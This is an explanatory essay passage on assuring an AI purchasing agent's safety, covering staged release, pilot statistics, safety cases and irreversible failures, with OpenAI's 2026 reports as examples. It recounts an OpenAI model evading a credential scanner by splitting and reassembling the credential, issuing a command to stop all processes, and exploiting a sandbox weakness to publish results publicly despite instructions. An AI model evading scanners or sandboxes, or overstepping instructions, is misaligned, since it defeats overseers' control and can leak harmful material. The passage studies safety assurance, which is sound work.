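*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out a research programme but doesn't contain a working guarantee for an agent that deals freely with the public. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded work on the tools the approach would need. For now, a firm can more realistically expect proofs about small components, such as a spending limit, than about everything an agent might do.

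### Releasing the agent in stages

With the four approaches so far, the firm tries to establish a claim before it deploys the agent. It could instead start with a small release and revise the claim as it observes the results. A pilot with live orders also avoids the differences between a simulated market and a real one.

The same statistics apply as before, so the firm needs 2,995 clean orders to claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Collecting them takes 15 working days at 200 orders a day. If the pilot covers a tenth of the orders, collecting them takes about seven months, and the market may have changed by then. Each expansion also needs a new decision. If the firm accepts a 5% risk of a false pass at each of five stages, the total risk could be as high as 25%. Limiting the risk to 1% per stage would keep the total to at most 5%, but would raise the requirement to 4,603 clean orders at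 each stage.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged internal release in which the company gave some staff limited access to a model it had trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model then misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case, a scanner blocked it from using an access credential to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

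OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had led to misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access.

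The episode supports OpenAI's view that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. It gives less evidence about how reliable the repaired system is, since OpenAI reports no failure rates and replayed only a small set of cases. OpenAI also says it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier, but this depends on how much the monitor can detect. OpenAI published the post on July 20, 2026, a week after the Hugging Face intrusion and the same day it connected its test agents to the attack. Those agents were in an evaluation, so the incident doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about internal use.

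### Safety cases

A firm can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The purchasing agent's safety case might start by claiming that at most one order in 1,000 is harmful. The firm could support this claim with a clean pilot, a program that keeps unusual orders away from the agent and a proof about the spending limit. It should also state what would defeat each part, such as the agent gaining permission to edit the supplier list, so that it knows what to watch for.

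AI developers have begun to use the method earlier, during training. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (one that trains a highly capable model). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected complexity.

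The guidelines cover three technical areas: training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that would block further progress and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how people would review the safety case. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and there must be a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem could invalidate the safety case.

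This last provision allows the argument to be revised, which is useful when nobody can fully describe the environment in advance. The dissent report also makes it harder for a team to overlook an assumption it wants to be true. But the people with a veto work for the company, and outsiders can judge the argument only if they can see the evidence, though the guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check it.

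As The Indian Express notes, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A good safety case for a training run might show that the model is unlikely to escape during the run, but it would not show how often a purchasing agent built on that model will pay a fraudster.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, and described three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to others. Moving to the next stage requires a safety review. In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on containment and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A model may therefore first have access to real websites and people's files when staff begin to use it, so the internal stage has to provide evidence about how it behaves with them.

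### Failures that nobody can undo

Staged release works best when the firm can detect failures and reverse them. Suppose a monitor immediately detects 90% of harmful orders, and the firm stops the agent at the first detection. On average, the agent will place about 1.1 harmful orders before it stops, whatever its failure rate. If each is a $100 order that the firm can return, the loss is small. If detection takes a five-day week, an agent that places 1,000 orders in that week with a 5% failure rate will place about 50 more harmful orders.

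The calculation is much less reassuring if a single failure is unacceptable. An average of 1.1 harmful orders is too many if one of them sends the firm's customer records to a stranger. A clean pilot doesn't help much either, because showing from live orders alone that such a failure happens at most once in a million orders would take about three million clean ones, or 60 years at 200 a day. If the failure did occur during the pilot, the firm would learn about it only after the harm was done.

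OpenAI's long-running model is a mild example. While working on a public contest to train a small language model efficiently, it was told to post its results only to an internal messaging channel, but the contest's instructions told participants to submit results on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its method on the website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used the method, and several later records cite it. The publication seems to have done little harm. If the model had published a dangerous method or someone's private data, people who had seen it would still have known it after the submission was closed.

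For failures like these, the safeguards must work before the first failure occurs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly reflects this. One of its five criteria for capabilities that need advance preparation is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework requires safeguards before deployment for models with a high level of such a capability, and also during development for those at the critical level.

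The firm can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it, as when the bank holds each payment for 24 hours. Otherwise, it can keep the action outside the agent's domain. An agent without access to customer records can't send them to anyone, as long as the access restrictions hold. Restricting access supports a claim better than monitoring does, but someone else then has to do any work that requires the records.

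In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar restriction for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human capabilities, and raise them only as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity can help developers estimate how capable a model is, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's misbehaviour a monitor would miss. To measure that, developers need examples of misbehaviour that they identified without relying on the monitor, and these may not resemble the failures that monitors overlook.
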